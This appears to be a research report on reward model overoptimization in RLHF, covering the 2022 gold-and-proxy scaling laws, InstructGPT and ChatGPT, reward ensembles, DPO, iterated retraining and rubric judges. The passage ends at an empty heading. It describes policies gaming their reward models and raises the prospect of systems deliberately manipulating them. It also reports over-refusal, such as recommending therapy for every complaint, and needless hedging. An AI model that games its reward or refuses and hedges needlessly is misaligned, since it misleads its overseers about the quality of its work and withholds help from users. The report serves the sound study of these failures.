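That does not quite follow, because large changes can produce the same line. Suppose the initial policy's scores are normally distributed with standard deviation s. The optimal policy, ρ·exp(r/β), then gains s²/β points at a KL divergence of s²/(2β²) nats, so the gain is exactly s·√(2·KL) at any divergence. For example, the policy gains 2 standard deviations at 2 nats and 4 at 8 nats.

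Bai and colleagues hoped the line would make training more predictable and help reveal unexpected behavior. But it tracks only the reward model's score, so it could stay straight while the replies got worse.

### Therapy for every complaint

Earlier in the same project, many policies gave the same exaggerated reply to every remotely sensitive message. For example, they recommended therapy whenever someone expressed the slightest displeasure. Bai and colleagues attributed this to over-optimization for harmlessness combined with under-optimization for helpfulness. On provocative prompts, the policy's scores had reached the upper tail of the scores in the human data, while on ordinary requests they were still well within the usual range.

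The labeling method contributed to the problem. Labelers picked the more harmful reply, so the data showed what to avoid but contained few examples of a thoughtful answer to a harmful request. A flat refusal was easy to learn and hard to improve on. The labels may therefore have been more at fault than the reward model. The researchers partly fixed the problem by training on a larger share of ordinary requests, and planned to have labelers choose the best reply in future.

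### InstructGPT becomes the default

Ouyang, Wu and colleagues (2022), in *Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback*, trained GPT-3 to follow the instructions that OpenAI's customers typed. They kept the usual KL penalty, with β = 0.02, to mitigate overoptimization, and added one term to the penalized reward:

γ E[log π(z)],

where z is text from GPT-3's original training data. This term, the pretraining mix, rewards the policy for still predicting ordinary text well, and its weight γ was 27.8 in the InstructGPT models.

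The researchers added the mix because reinforcement learning had made the model worse at some standard tests. The scores below are for the 175-billion-parameter models, with a few solved examples in each prompt. The first two tests measure reading comprehension, and in HellaSwag the model picks the most sensible continuation of a passage.

| Test | GPT-3 | Supervised training | RLHF without the mix | RLHF with the mix |
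|---|---|---|---|---|
| SQuAD | 69.8 | 65.9 | 52.0 | 69.9 |
| DROP | 35.3 | 35.9 | 27.8 | 33.3 |
| HellaSwag | 79.1 | 74.1 | 75.9 | 82.0 |
| French–English translation | 39.9 | 35.1 | 26.6 | 36.8 |

These losses are a side effect rather than overoptimization, because labelers still liked the models' answers to customers' prompts. When Ouyang and colleagues raised the KL penalty coefficient β to 2, a hundred times its usual value, in tests on the 1.3-billion-parameter model, scores on SQuAD and DROP still did not fully recover, and the reward fell sharply. The penalty measures how far the policy has moved on customers' prompts, so it probably does little to protect skills that those prompts rarely require.

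The penalty did affect the quality of the answers. Even with the pretraining mix, labelers rated policies poorly when β was 0 or 2 and highest when it was about 0.01 to 0.02. The low rating at 0 is consistent with overoptimization, although a loss of variety could also explain it. Anthropic, by contrast, found its penalty so weak that it might as well have been absent.

To address an old concern about testing a model on the people who trained it, Ouyang and colleagues hired a separate group of labelers, who preferred InstructGPT to GPT-3 about as often as the original group did. However, both groups came from the same vendors. The model also tended to hedge. When asked what happens when someone fires a cannonball at a pumpkin at high speed, it replied that nobody could accurately predict the result. The researchers suspected that they had caused this hedging by telling labelers to reward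 humility.

On January 27, 2022, InstructGPT models became the default in OpenAI's paid API for developers. OpenAI's announcement, *Aligning language models to follow instructions* (2022), calls this the first use of the company's alignment research in a product. An earlier version, trained only on demonstrations, had been available since January 2021. The announcement warned customers about invented facts, toxic output and worse performance on standard tests, and Axios' *An AI to follow instructions* (2022) repeated the warning that the model was "far from fully aligned". The research paper mentions overoptimization, but the announcement does not.

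In a footnote to the announcement, OpenAI said that the models customers received used the same human feedback but a "slightly different training method", which it promised to describe later. The paper shows what the developers knew by January 2022, but because of this difference it is uncertain evidence of how hard they had optimized the product against a reward model. Later that year, Gao and colleagues reused the InstructGPT set-up to measure overoptimization directly.

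### ChatGPT and its stock phrases

OpenAI released ChatGPT as a free research preview on November 30, 2022, according to VentureBeat's *OpenAI CEO admits ChatGPT risks*. The company had trained it on conversations using the InstructGPT method, with several rounds of reinforcement learning against reward models.

In its launch post for ChatGPT, OpenAI (2022) acknowledged that the model was often too wordy and overused certain phrases, such as restating that it was a language model trained by OpenAI. OpenAI attributed these problems to trainers' preference for longer answers that look more comprehensive and to "well-known over-optimization issues". For the over-optimization issues, it cited the 2020 summarization paper and the scaling laws that Gao and colleagues had published the month before.

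These causes correspond to the two gaps in a learned reward. Trainers may like long answers more than users do, and the reward model may exaggerate the trainers' preference, as happened in 2020. A sentence repeated across many replies also resembles, in a much milder form, the template that filled the worst Reddit summaries.

OpenAI published no figures with this diagnosis and did not say how much each cause contributed, or whether a less heavily optimized version would have pleased people more. The post is therefore good evidence of what the developers believed but weak evidence of the mechanism. The developers were probably well informed, since the post credits John Schulman and Jacob Hilton, two of the scaling-laws paper's three authors, among the people who worked on ChatGPT. By their own account, they released a model with a mild form of a failure that their laboratory had already studied.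 They also asked users to report problems "that we are not already aware of".

### Publications and releases, 2017–2022

OpenAI released the InstructGPT paper on the same day as the API change (AIwire, 2022), although the preprint, *Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback*, is dated March 4.

| Date | Event | Evidence or statement about overoptimization |
|---|---|---|
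| 2017 | Publication: Atari agents trained on human comparisons | Endless rallies when the reward model stops learning |
| 2018 | Publication: second Atari study | Predicted reward rises while the game score collapses |
| September 2019 | Publication: GPT-2 trained on human preferences | Gibberish without a KL penalty |
| September 2020 | Publication: Reddit summaries | Labelers' ratings fall under heavy optimization |
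| January 2021 | Release: early InstructGPT in OpenAI's API | None; trained on demonstrations only |
| December 2021 | Publication: WebGPT, by Nakano and colleagues | Reward model "can easily be overoptimized" |
| January 27, 2022 | Release and publication: InstructGPT becomes the API default | KL penalty included to limit it |
| April 2022 | Publication: Anthropic's assistant, by Bai and colleagues | Scores from two reward models separate |
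| October 2022 | Publication: scaling laws for overoptimization | Measured against a larger reward model |
| November 30, 2022 | Release: ChatGPT | OpenAI names it as a partial cause of wordiness and stock phrases |

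## The 2022 scaling laws for proxy and gold reward

OpenAI's Reddit experiment had produced a curve for only one reward model, and that took an estimated 150-plus hours of labeling. Repeating it for dozens of reward models, with enough points to fit a formula, would have been too expensive, so Gao and colleagues replaced the labelers with a large reward model. They released their results on October 19, 2022, six weeks before ChatGPT came out.

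### The gold model and its proxies

The gold model was the 6-billion-parameter reward model from InstructGPT. A policy, usually with 1.2 billion parameters, first learned to imitate InstructGPT's human demonstrations and then wrote pairs of answers to the same prompts. Gao and colleagues scored both answers with the gold model and marked the higher-scoring one as preferred. They made 100,000 such comparisons, kept 10 percent for testing, and trained proxy reward models with 3 million to 3 billion parameters on the rest. They then optimized the policy against each proxy and tracked the gold score. They left out two smaller proxies that barely beat chance.

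These labels were more consistent than human ones because the answer with the higher gold model score was always labeled as preferred. The researchers had also tried drawing labels at random, but the results were noisier.

"Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization" shifts every reward model's scores so that the initial policy averages zero, and scales the gold scores to a variance of 1. A gold reward of 1 is therefore one standard deviation above the initial policy's average.

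The researchers optimized with PPO, mostly without a KL penalty, and with best-of-n sampling. OpenAI's *Measuring Goodhart's law*, a post from April 2022, explains why best-of-n suits this kind of study. A researcher could measure its effect by repeatedly drawing n answers, keeping the one with the highest proxy score, and looking up its gold score. But one large batch of N answers is enough to cover every n up to N. The researcher ranks the batch by proxy score, from 1 for the worst answer to N for the best. The answer with rank i wins in C(i − 1, n − 1) of the C(N, n) possible groups of n, where C(a, b) is the number of ways to choose b things from a. Weighting each answer's gold score by that fraction and adding up the results gives the expected gold score for best-of-n. With four answers and n = 2, for example, the top answer wins three of the six possible pairs, the second wins two,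 the third wins one, and the worst wins none.

### Two formulas

Anthropic had noticed that reward rises roughly in line with the square root of the KL divergence, so Gao and colleagues wrote their laws in terms of d = √KL. For best-of-n sampling, the gold reward is

R = d(α − βd),

and for reinforcement learning it is

R = d(α − β log d).

Here β is a coefficient fitted to the gold scores, unrelated to the KL penalty coefficient, also written as β in earlier sections. Both α and β depend on the proxy and on the optimization method. In each formula, α determines how fast the gold reward rises and β determines how soon it starts to fall.

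The researchers chose these formulas by trying several shapes and keeping the ones that fitted best, not by deriving them from a theory. The slope of the reinforcement-learning formula becomes infinite as d approaches zero, which is an obvious defect. Replacing log d with log(1 + d) fixes this, but that version extrapolated substantially worse. They also tried a power law, d(α − βd^γ), which needs a third coefficient. Its best fits had small values of γ, and as γ shrinks, (d^γ − 1)/γ approaches log d, so the power law roughly reduced to the formula they already had.

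Later theory supports the early part of the curve. In an idealized model where true rewards follow a normal distribution with standard deviation σ, Aouad and colleagues prove that no policy at a divergence of K nats can gain more than σ√(2K), or about 1.41d when σ = 1. This bound explains why the gain should grow no faster than d, but not why it should turn down in the way either formula describes.

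### Where the gold reward peaks

The gold reward peaks where its slope with respect to d is zero. For best-of-n, the slope is α − 2βd, so the peak is at d = α/(2β), where the gold reward is α²/(4β). For reinforcement learning, the slope is α − β log d − β, so the peak is at d = exp(α/β − 1), where the gold reward is βd.

In an invented best-of-n example with α = 1 and β = 0.2, the gold reward peaks at d = 2.5, which is a divergence of 6.25 nats. By the usual formula, reaching that divergence takes about 1,400 samples.

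| Samples (n) | KL divergence (nats) | d | Gold reward |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| 4 | 0.64 | 0.80 | 0.67 |
| 64 | 3.17 | 1.78 | 1.15 |
| 1,400 | 6.25 | 2.50 | 1.25 |
| 60,000 | 10.0 | 3.16 | 1.16 |
| 200 billion | 25.0 | 5.00 | 0 |

Best-of-n achieves more than half of the possible gain with four samples and 92 percent of it with 64. Going from 1,400 samples to 60,000 lowers the gold reward very little, because the divergence grows only with the logarithm of the number of samples. With these coefficients, a developer would run out of computing budget long before best-of-n seriously reduced the gold reward.

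Reinforcement learning can reach much larger KL divergences. With the invented coefficients α = 1 and β = 0.4, the gold reward peaks at 1.79 when d = 4.48, or about 20 nats, and returns to zero at 148 nats. Under the reinforcement-learning formula, the KL divergence at that zero point is always about 7.4 times its value at the peak, whatever the coefficients, compared with 4 times for best-of-n. The decline is therefore slower in relative terms, but a training run can easily reach that point if nobody stops it.

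### A prediction tested at 60,000 samples

Gao and colleagues chose the best-of-n formula when they had seen data only up to n = 1,000, or about 6 nats. They then ran the experiment with up to 60,000 samples, about 10 nats, and the formula predicted the new gold scores accurately.

This is better evidence than a good fit to existing data, because they could not have picked the formula to suit results they didn't have yet. The extrapolation was still fairly modest, extending d by only about 30 percent, from 2.4 to 3.2. For reinforcement learning, they used a weaker test, fitting the formula to the early part of curves they had already collected and comparing it with the rest.

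OpenAI had already reported in its April post that in tasks such as summarization, reinforcement learning typically reached a distance of around 10 nats before the true objective began to fall. It calculated that best-of-n would need about 60,000 samples to reach that distance. OpenAI therefore had a rough figure for the onset of overoptimization months before it released ChatGPT.

The proxy scores were harder to predict than the gold scores. They looked almost linear when plotted against d, but a straight line fit poorly, and extrapolations from low divergences came out too low. This matters in practice because the proxy score is the one a developer can see. Predicting the gold score requires α and β, and fitting those requires some gold measurements.

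### Larger reward models, more data, larger policies

The researchers could optimize further against larger proxies before the gold score began to fall. With the policy and the amount of data held constant, both best-of-n coefficients changed smoothly with proxy size, roughly in proportion to its logarithm. For reinforcement learning, the researchers could use the same α for every proxy size, while β fell as the proxy grew. They could then predict the peak gold score for a given proxy size.

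Small changes in β have a large effect on the peak for reinforcement learning, which depends on exp(α/β). In the invented example, lowering β from 0.40 to 0.35 moves the peak from 20 to 41 nats of KL divergence and raises the peak reward from 1.79 to 2.24.

More data also helped, but only above a threshold. With fewer than about 2,000 comparisons, proxies of every size performed little better than chance. Training on new comparisons helped more than repeating old ones. Random guessing gives a loss of 0.693. The average loss was 0.686 after one pass through 2,000 comparisons and 0.684 after four passes through the same ones, while one pass through 8,000 different comparisons reduced it to 0.655. Gao and colleagues were surprised that larger proxies did not pass the threshold much earlier than small ones, and warned that this contradicted other findings inside OpenAI and might be peculiar to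 their setup.

They also suspected that two proxies with the same loss on held-out comparisons would be equally robust, whether they reached that loss through a bigger model or more data. If so, developers could estimate robustness by measuring the loss before any reinforcement learning. Their results only weakly supported this hypothesis. The Atari researchers had found that loss poorly predicted which games would fail, but they compared different games rather than different reward models for one task.

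The coefficients did not follow a clean trend with the amount of data, so the paper gives a scaling law for proxy size but not for data. Aouad and colleagues proposed a law for data four years later. They used a 70-billion-parameter gold model, varied the number of comparisons M from 600 to 300,000, and found the highest gold reward that best-of-n could reach with each proxy. For their smallest proxies, a curve in √(log M) explained 99.2 percent of the variation, compared with 80.3 percent for √M. A curve in log M explained 99.0 percent, which was not significantly different from the √(log M) result for proxies of that size. Under either curve, each further gain in gold reward requires multiplying the number of comparisons.

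Policy size had little effect on overoptimization when Gao and colleagues compared policies with 1.2 and 6 billion parameters. The larger policy's gold score started higher and rose less, but it peaked at almost the same KL divergence, and the gap between proxy and gold scores was nearly the same. A larger policy might have been expected to overoptimize sooner because it could be better at finding the reward model's mistakes. One explanation they considered is that training against a reward model resembles updating a prior belief, with the initial policy as the prior. On that view, a larger policy is a more accurate model of the human demonstrations but doesn't optimize any harder. Two sizes are too few to establish a trend, and they listed this among the gaps in their work.

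### Why a nat is not a fixed amount of optimization

At the same KL divergence, best-of-n gained more gold reward than reinforcement learning but also overoptimized more. Best-of-n only picks among answers the initial policy already writes. Reinforcement learning changes the policy a little at each step, building on the previous step, and without a penalty its KL divergence grew roughly with the square of the number of steps. Some of those changes alter the text without affecting either reward. But a small, well-aimed change could transform a policy's behavior while adding very few nats of KL divergence. Gao and colleagues therefore advised against using KL divergence to compare optimization methods.

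When they plotted gold reward against proxy reward instead, the two methods looked much more alike. Reinforcement learning at first needed a larger rise in proxy reward to match best-of-n's gold reward, but its gold reward eventually peaked higher.

The usual KL figure also measures only the divergence of the trained policy from the initial one. *Theoretical Limits of Language Model Alignment* (2026) shows that the reward gain depends on the sum of this divergence and the one in the reverse direction. The two can be very different. For best-of-1,000, the upper bounds in *Information Theoretic Guarantees For Policy Alignment In Large Language Models* (2024) are 5.9 nats in the usual direction and 992 nats in the reverse. The reverse bound is so much larger because best-of-1,000 almost never returns a low-ranked answer.

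Beirami and colleagues showed that 5.9 is only an upper bound, so the true divergence at the far end of the best-of-n curves may be somewhat smaller than the plotted value.

### The KL penalty as early stopping

To test the KL penalty, Gao and colleagues trained a 1.2-billion-parameter policy against a proxy of the same size with several penalty coefficients, and plotted the gold reward against the policy's KL divergence from its starting point. A stronger penalty made the policy settle at a lower divergence, but the gold reward at any given divergence was the same as without a penalty. Training without a penalty and stopping at the same divergence would therefore have given the same gold reward.

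At the same divergence, policies trained with the penalty had higher proxy scores than those trained without it but no measurable gain in gold reward, so the penalty widened the gap between the two rewards. The researchers therefore turned it off in all their other reinforcement-learning experiments.

A reader of Gao and colleagues' summary on an online forum found this shocking, because the penalized and unpenalized runs evidently produced different policies and the gold model happened to score them the same. The reader also argued that the result could not hold for very good proxies, because if a proxy is almost identical to the gold model, a higher proxy score at the same distance must also mean a higher gold score. In reply, one of the researchers guessed that penalized runs take many more steps to reach a given distance, and that the extra steps "do something weird", possibly exploiting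 the proxy further. In that case the effect might disappear as proxies improve.

The researchers were less confident in this result than in the others. They had seen it in other environments, but it had not appeared with some other training settings. PPO itself limits how far each update moves the policy from a recent version, which also slows the drift from the initial policy. The researchers did not know why this indirect limit seemed to cause less overoptimization than an explicit penalty.

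If the result is right, a moderate penalty would stop a policy near its peak, which fits the InstructGPT finding that labelers liked policies best when the penalty was moderate. The experiment did not test the penalty's other effects, such as keeping outputs varied.

### Four kinds of Goodhart effect

To explain why the gold reward falls, *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization* draws on *Categorizing Variants of Goodhart's Law* (Manheim and Garrabrant, 2018), which distinguishes four ways that optimizing a measure can break its connection to a goal.

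A regressional effect comes from noise. Suppose the proxy score equals the gold score X plus an independent error Z, both following a normal distribution with a mean of zero. Then among outputs with a proxy score of c, the average gold score is

c · Var(X) / (Var(X) + Var(Z)).

If the error has a quarter of the variance of the gold score, the average gold score is 0.8 times the proxy score, so outputs that score 3 on the proxy average 2.4 on the gold score. The proxy overestimates the outputs it ranks highest. But the average gold score still rises with the proxy score, so this kind of noise can't produce a peak.

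An extremal effect appears when optimization moves into a region where the old relationship between proxy and gold reward no longer holds. In one example from Gao and colleagues, longer answers are always better in the reward model's training data, so the model learns to reward length. A policy then writes answers longer than any in the data, where extra length no longer helps. Gao and colleagues had seen policies write very long answers in other experiments with the InstructGPT setup. The strange answer in this report's invented opening example is another extremal case.

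A causal effect arises when someone changes the measure without changing what made it informative. Manheim and Garrabrant give the example of a teacher who alters students' grades, which doesn't improve their learning. Similarly, answer length might correlate with quality only because informative answers tend to be long. Padding an answer would then raise its reward-model score without adding information.

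An adversarial effect occurs when another agent exploits the measure to serve its own goals. For a reward model, that agent would be a policy that deliberately manipulates the proxy.

Gao and colleagues attribute the gap between the slope of the proxy score and α to regressional effects, and most of β to extremal effects. They expect causal effects to behave much like regressional ones. Suppose that in the invented best-of-n example the proxy score rises by 1.25 for each unit of d. The gold score peaks at d = 2.5, where it is 1.25 and the proxy score is 3.125. The difference in slopes accounts for 0.25 × 2.5 = 0.625 of the 1.875 gap, and the β term accounts for the other 0.2 × 2.5² = 1.25. On their reading, noise caused a third of the gap and unfamiliar outputs caused most of the rest.

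This is an interpretation, because no experiment separated the noise from the unfamiliar outputs. It also works less well for reinforcement learning, where the size of α depends on the unit of KL divergence. Changing from nats to bits multiplies d by a constant, and since the formula contains log d, some of the β term moves into α. With α = 1, β = 0.4 and the same proxy slope, the change of unit alone would shrink the estimated regressional gap per unit of distance from 0.25 to 0.18. When a forum reader doubted that the effects could be separated so cleanly, Gao and colleagues replied that some regressional effects could be, but agreed that the rest was "a bit blurry".

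Noise might even explain part of the fall in gold reward if its errors are heavy-tailed, meaning that huge mistakes are uncommon but not vanishingly rare. The argument that gold reward must keep rising assumes they are rarer than that. *Catastrophic Goodhart*, a 2024 paper, shows that with heavy-tailed errors, some policies can earn arbitrarily high proxy reward while being no more useful than the initial model, even under a KL penalty, because the highest scores come almost entirely from error. Gao and colleagues had already written that the peak must come either from noise that breaks their assumptions or from another kind of Goodhart effect, and they thought extremal effects were the more likely cause.

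### Retraining in rounds

Anthropic retrained its reward models roughly every week on comparisons from its latest policies. Gao and colleagues used their formula to estimate how much this should help. They assumed that α and β stay the same in every round and that distances add up, so that k rounds of length d/k cover a total distance of d. Each round then gains (d/k)(α − β log(d/k)), and k rounds gain

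R = d(α − β log d + β log k).

Over the same total distance d, k rounds gain βd log k more gold reward than a single round. In the invented reinforcement-learning example, a single round to d = 4.48 gains 1.79, and four rounds would gain 2.49 more than that. The α term doesn't change, so retraining should reduce extremal effects but not regressional ones.

The formula can't be right for large k. As k grows, the predicted reward increases without limit even though the policy moves no further in total, because each round covers a smaller distance and the slope of the reinforcement-learning formula becomes infinite as d approaches 0. In this example the prediction passes the theoretical ceiling of 1.41d at 13 rounds. Gao and colleagues acknowledged that the result could hold only up to some number of rounds, and left finding that number to later research.

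Three years later, Wolf, Kirk and Musolesi (2025), in *Reward Model Overoptimisation in Iterated RLHF*, ran four rounds of RLHF with a 7-billion-parameter gold model, much smaller proxies and a 410-million-parameter policy. Retraining reduced overoptimization. The gold reward collapsed and became negative beyond about 200 nats in the first round, but stayed positive in the fourth. Most methods improved little after the third round, though, and some overoptimization remained after the fourth.

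The best results came from training each new reward model on all the comparisons so far and restarting the policy from its initial version. When the policy instead continued from the previous round, as the formula assumes, it did not recover from early overoptimization. This casts doubt on the idea that gains from successive rounds add up, but it isn't a clean test of the formula. The formula divides a fixed distance into shorter rounds, while Wolf and colleagues ran every round for the same large number of steps.

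### What the gold model leaves out

Gao and colleagues cautioned that their policies were too weak to manipulate a reward model deliberately. The curves may not hold for later systems that can, so they advised care in extrapolating them. They also studied only one set of tasks in detail, mostly with default PPO settings, though results with WebGPT looked similar.

Another limit is that the gold model and the proxies were all built on GPT-3 models, and the researchers noted that reward models tend to be substantially correlated. If the gold model shares some of a proxy's mistakes, it will give high scores to outputs that people would reject, and the measured gold reward will peak later than human ratings would. Heavily optimized answers may also be unlike anything in the gold model's training data. These problems don't matter within the experiment, where the gold score is the truth by definition,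 but they matter to anyone who wants to use the peak to estimate when human ratings would start to fall.

The paper's only printed example shows how far the gold score can be from the truth. The prompt was the riddle "What is full of holes but still holds water?" The table lists, for each n, the answer that a 12-million-parameter proxy ranked highest.

| Samples (n) | Answer chosen | Proxy score | Gold score |
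|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | A confused passage about mussels | −0.19 | −0.52 |
| 3 | A pipe that has trouble staying full | 0.03 | −0.02 |
| 10 | A sponge | 0.23 | 0.48 |
| 30 | Something for stirring or moving liquid | 0.65 | −0.15 |
| 100 to 1,000 | A tornado | 0.90 | −0.34 |
| 3,000 to 10,000 | A bore hole | 0.90 | 0.27 |
| 30,000 | A pothole | 0.95 | 0.55 |

The researchers point out that the gold scores for a single question don't follow the smooth curve they found when averaging over many. The proxy chose the riddle's correct answer, a sponge, from 10 samples, but chose a different answer from 30. The gold model also wrongly scored the pothole above the sponge, and it gave its highest score to the answer the proxy chose from 30,000 samples.

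The gold model both supplies the labels and judges the result, so the experiment leaves out any gap between the labels and what the designers want. Gao and colleagues thought this gap plausibly accounted for most of the difficulty of giving an AI system the right objective, and their paper cites the robot hand that only appeared to grasp an object as an example. The method would also have missed the 2019 summarizer's copying, because the labelers themselves preferred copied sentences.

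## Whether the curve holds outside the original experiments

Gao and colleagues measured their curves under unusually clean conditions. Every synthetic label agreed with the gold model, and the policy, proxies and gold model all came from OpenAI. The earlier experiment with Reddit summaries had found a similar fall in human ratings, but it tested only one reward model. Later researchers changed parts of the 2022 design, which helps show whether the peak was an artifact of that design.

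### Noisy labels and several reward models

Coste, Anwar and colleagues (2024) rebuilt the experiment with public models in *Reward Model Ensembles Help Mitigate Overoptimization*. Their policy was a 1.4-billion-parameter Pythia model, and their gold model was a 7-billion-parameter reward model from AlpacaFarm, a public toolkit for simulating human feedback. Human labelers often disagree around 25 percent of the time, so the researchers ran the experiment both with clean labels and with 25 percent of the labels flipped at random.

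With a single proxy, the gold reward still rose and then fell, whether or not some labels were randomly flipped. The peak therefore doesn't depend on perfectly consistent labels or on OpenAI's models. But random flips are a fairly mild test. The better answer is still labeled as better in three comparisons out of four, so a reward model with enough data can average out the errors, but not a bias that labelers share, such as a preference for long answers.

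The researchers mainly wanted to know whether several reward models would be harder to exploit than one. They trained five on the same comparisons with different random seeds and combined the scores in three ways: the average, the lowest score, and the average minus a multiple of the variance. The invented scores below show how the three differ when the multiple is 0.5.

| Answer | Five scores | Average | Lowest | Average minus half the variance |
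|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 1.0, 1.1, 0.9, 1.0, 1.0 | 1.0 | 0.9 | 1.0 |
| Strange | 5.0, 0.5, 0.5, 0.5, 0.5 | 1.4 | 0.5 | −0.2 |

One mistaken reward model is enough to make the average favor the strange answer. The other two rules favor the ordinary one.

In best-of-n sampling with up to 12,500 answers, a KL divergence of about 8.4 nats, those two rules showed no overoptimization. Averaging still led to overoptimization when the labels were noisy. At the largest n, ensembles scored up to about 30 percent higher than single reward models with clean labels and up to about 75 percent higher with noisy ones. Some of that advantage comes from comparing them at the largest n, after the single models' scores had peaked.

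With PPO, the two cautious rules reduced the fall in gold reward but prevented it only when combined with a small KL penalty (coefficient 0.01). With a single reward model, preventing the fall took a penalty 20 times larger, which left the gold reward noticeably lower.

Later work has qualified these results. Five reward models trained on the same data can share a mistake, and no combination of their scores will then reveal it. Ensembles "mitigate but do not eliminate reward hacking", according to the title of a 2024 paper by Jacob Eisenstein and others that Wolf and colleagues cite. In their own experiments, Wolf and colleagues found that averaging the reward models from successive rounds gave no significant gain over using the latest one.

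### Training on preferences without a reward model

By 2024, many developers had stopped training a separate reward model. Direct preference optimization (DPO), the best-known alternative, starts from the formula for the optimal policy, π ∝ ρ·exp(r/β). Solving it for the reward gives

r(x, y) = β log(π(y|x) / ρ(y|x)) + β log Z.

The last term is the same for every answer to a prompt, so it cancels when two answers are compared. Substituting the rest into the reward model's loss gives

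−log σ(β log(π(y1|x) / ρ(y1|x)) − β log(π(y2|x) / ρ(y2|x))),

where y1 is the preferred answer. A developer can minimize this loss directly on a fixed set of comparisons. There is no separate score to maximize and the policy generates no new answers during training, so it might seem that there is nothing to overoptimize.

Rafailov, Chittepu and colleagues (2024), in *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization in Direct Alignment Algorithms*, tested DPO and two variants with different loss functions, IPO and SLiC. They trained Pythia models of 1, 2.8 and 6.9 billion parameters on OpenAI's comparisons of Reddit summaries, using seven values of β for each method. GPT-4 then compared the models' summaries with human-written references.

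With all three methods, win rates rose and then fell as the KL divergence grew. Under a weak KL constraint, most of the 6.9-billion-parameter runs peaked within the first quarter of a single pass through the data. The smallest models began to decline almost immediately, while the largest IPO model showed little or no decline.

Gao and colleagues found that the policy's size made little difference but the reward model's size made a large one. In DPO, one network is both the policy and the reward model, so the better results from larger models don't contradict that finding.

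But the cause of the fall may be different. DPO's loss depends only on the gap between two answers, so it can improve while both become less likely, as long as the worse one's probability falls by a larger factor. If the preferred answer's probability halves and the other's falls to a tenth, the difference in log ratios rises from 0 to 1.6 and the loss improves. The lost probability moves to answers that nobody compared. Rafailov and colleagues found that preferred summaries did become less likely during training. The output improved at first, but beyond some point win rates fell as the probability kept dropping.

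They also fitted the 2022 reinforcement-learning formula, d(α − β log d), to the win rates, where β is again a fitted coefficient. Its typical error was half that of a quadratic in the KL divergence. But a quadratic in d fitted about as well, and the 2022 best-of-n formula, d(α − βd), is a quadratic in d. These results support using the square root of KL but don't establish which formula is right. Neither can hold at every distance, because both eventually fall without limit and a win rate can't go below zero.

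### Fresh comparisons in later rounds

Under the 2022 formula for retraining in rounds, two rounds should add 0.69βd to the gold reward, three should add 1.10βd, and four should add 1.39βd. Each extra round should therefore help less than the one before, which is broadly consistent with the leveling-off that Wolf and colleagues found after the third round.

Their best method reused all earlier comparisons, so its reward models also had more data each time. But when the researchers used only the latest comparisons, or a fixed-size sample from every round, the final policies still did much better than the first round's. So fresh comparisons helped even without a larger dataset.

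When each round continued from the previous policy instead of restarting, the average gold reward never rose above zero in the third or fourth round. The researchers attributed this to a loss of variety in the policy's outputs after prolonged training.

Average scores also made the repaired reward models look somewhat better than they were. The proxy and gold averages moved closer together over four rounds, but in every round the mismatch between the full distributions of scores grew again at high KL divergence.

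### Scores from written criteria

Newer training methods often replace the reward model with another kind of evaluator. The survey *Reward Hacking in the Era of Large Models* (Wang, Tian and colleagues, 2026) argues that human preferences, AI judges and automatic checkers all have the same weakness because each reduces a complicated goal to a simpler score.

Yang, Guo and colleagues (2026), in *Rubric Dropout*, tested this with rubrics, which are lists of written criteria for each prompt. They trained Qwen3 models with GRPO, a reinforcement-learning method that scores each answer relative to others for the same prompt. During training, the reward was the weighted share of criteria that GPT-4o mini, an inexpensive language model, judged an answer to have met.

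Every 20 steps, the training judge and a stronger one, Claude Sonnet 4.6, whose grades were the gold score, graded the same answers to a separate set of questions. The stronger judge cost 20 times as much, too much to use on every training answer.

In the medical run with the 8-billion-parameter model, the gold score and the training judge's score both rose at first. The gold score peaked at 31.2 percent near step 240 and then declined, while the training judge's score climbed to 72 percent. The gap between them grew from 29 to 44 percentage points. In the science run, the gold score fell 21.5 points from its peak, to about 46 percent at step 600. Gold scores for the 1.7- and 4-billion-parameter models also declined in both subjects.

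Yang and colleagues point out that a judge with a constant bias would shift the whole curve up or down without bending it. They acknowledge that this doesn't rule out a gold judge whose errors change as the policy changes. Poor transfer to new questions can't fully explain the result either, because the two judges graded the same answers and their scores moved in opposite directions.

The researchers then removed a random 30 or 50 percent of the criteria at each training step, so that the policy could not rely on any one of them being rewarded. In the science run, this reduced the fall from 21.5 points to 18.0 and 16.4, which were still large declines.

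This is good evidence that the rise and fall isn't limited to networks trained on pairwise comparisons. It doesn't test the 2022 formulas, because the curves plot scores against training steps rather than KL divergence.

### When the curve has another shape

An imperfect proxy doesn't always produce a peak. *Optimizing the Score, Losing Sight of the Task* (Wahi, 2026) gives a simple counterexample, a proxy that overrates every answer by the same amount. It still ranks the answers perfectly, so choosing its top answer from a larger batch never lowers the expected quality.

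Khalaf, Mayrink Verdun and colleagues (2025), in *Inference-Time Reward Hacking in Large Language Models*, looked for general conditions for best-of-n and similar sampling methods. They ordered answers by proxy score, from rank 0 to rank 1, and asked how the true reward changes along that ranking. They concluded that four curves are possible, depending on the slope at the two ends.

| Expected true reward as n grows | Slope at the bottom of the ranking | Slope at the top |
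|---|---|---|
| Rises throughout | Zero or positive | Zero or positive |
| Rises, then falls | Positive | Negative |
| Falls, then rises | Negative | Positive |
| Falls throughout | Zero or negative | Zero or negative |

The second row is the familiar case, where a proxy can rank most answers correctly and still overrate a few at the top. Best-of-n chooses those few more often as n grows. In a test with 60,000 answers to one prompt, Khalaf and colleagues made the true reward decline among the answers with the highest proxy scores, and the expected true reward rose and then fell as n increased.

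Their theorem is too strong, however, because it allows any bounded true reward. Suppose that an answer at rank u has a true reward of u − u^10 + u^100. This rises at both ends, so the table predicts steady improvement. The expected reward under best-of-n is

n/(n + 1) − n/(n + 10) + n/(n + 100),

which rises to 0.55 at n = 4, falls to 0.45 at n = 25 and then climbs to 0.92 at n = 1,000. The proof applies a result about a fixed function to one that changes with n. For best-of-n, the limit of one turning point does hold if the true reward changes direction at most once along the ranking. Without that condition, even four shapes are too few.

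In some systems, the true reward has no initial rise. In *Better Call Reward*, Sahoo and Shenk (2026) trained an 8-billion-parameter model on yes-or-no legal questions, using a proxy reward that favored citations, legal jargon and length but not correct answers. The proxy reward climbed from −0.5 to 1.7 while the true reward stayed near zero. Accuracy fell from 50 to 7.2 percent, almost entirely because the model stopped giving answers in the required form. The true reward hardly moved because it scored a missing answer as 0 and a wrong one as −1.

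The researchers could not tell whether the model had learned to avoid answering or had run out of space. The reward favored answers longer than the 256-token limit, and the required yes or no came last, so the limit could have cut it off. Either way, the proxy was almost unrelated to correctness from the start, so it's unsurprising that optimizing it brought no early improvement.

### When the evaluators are wrong

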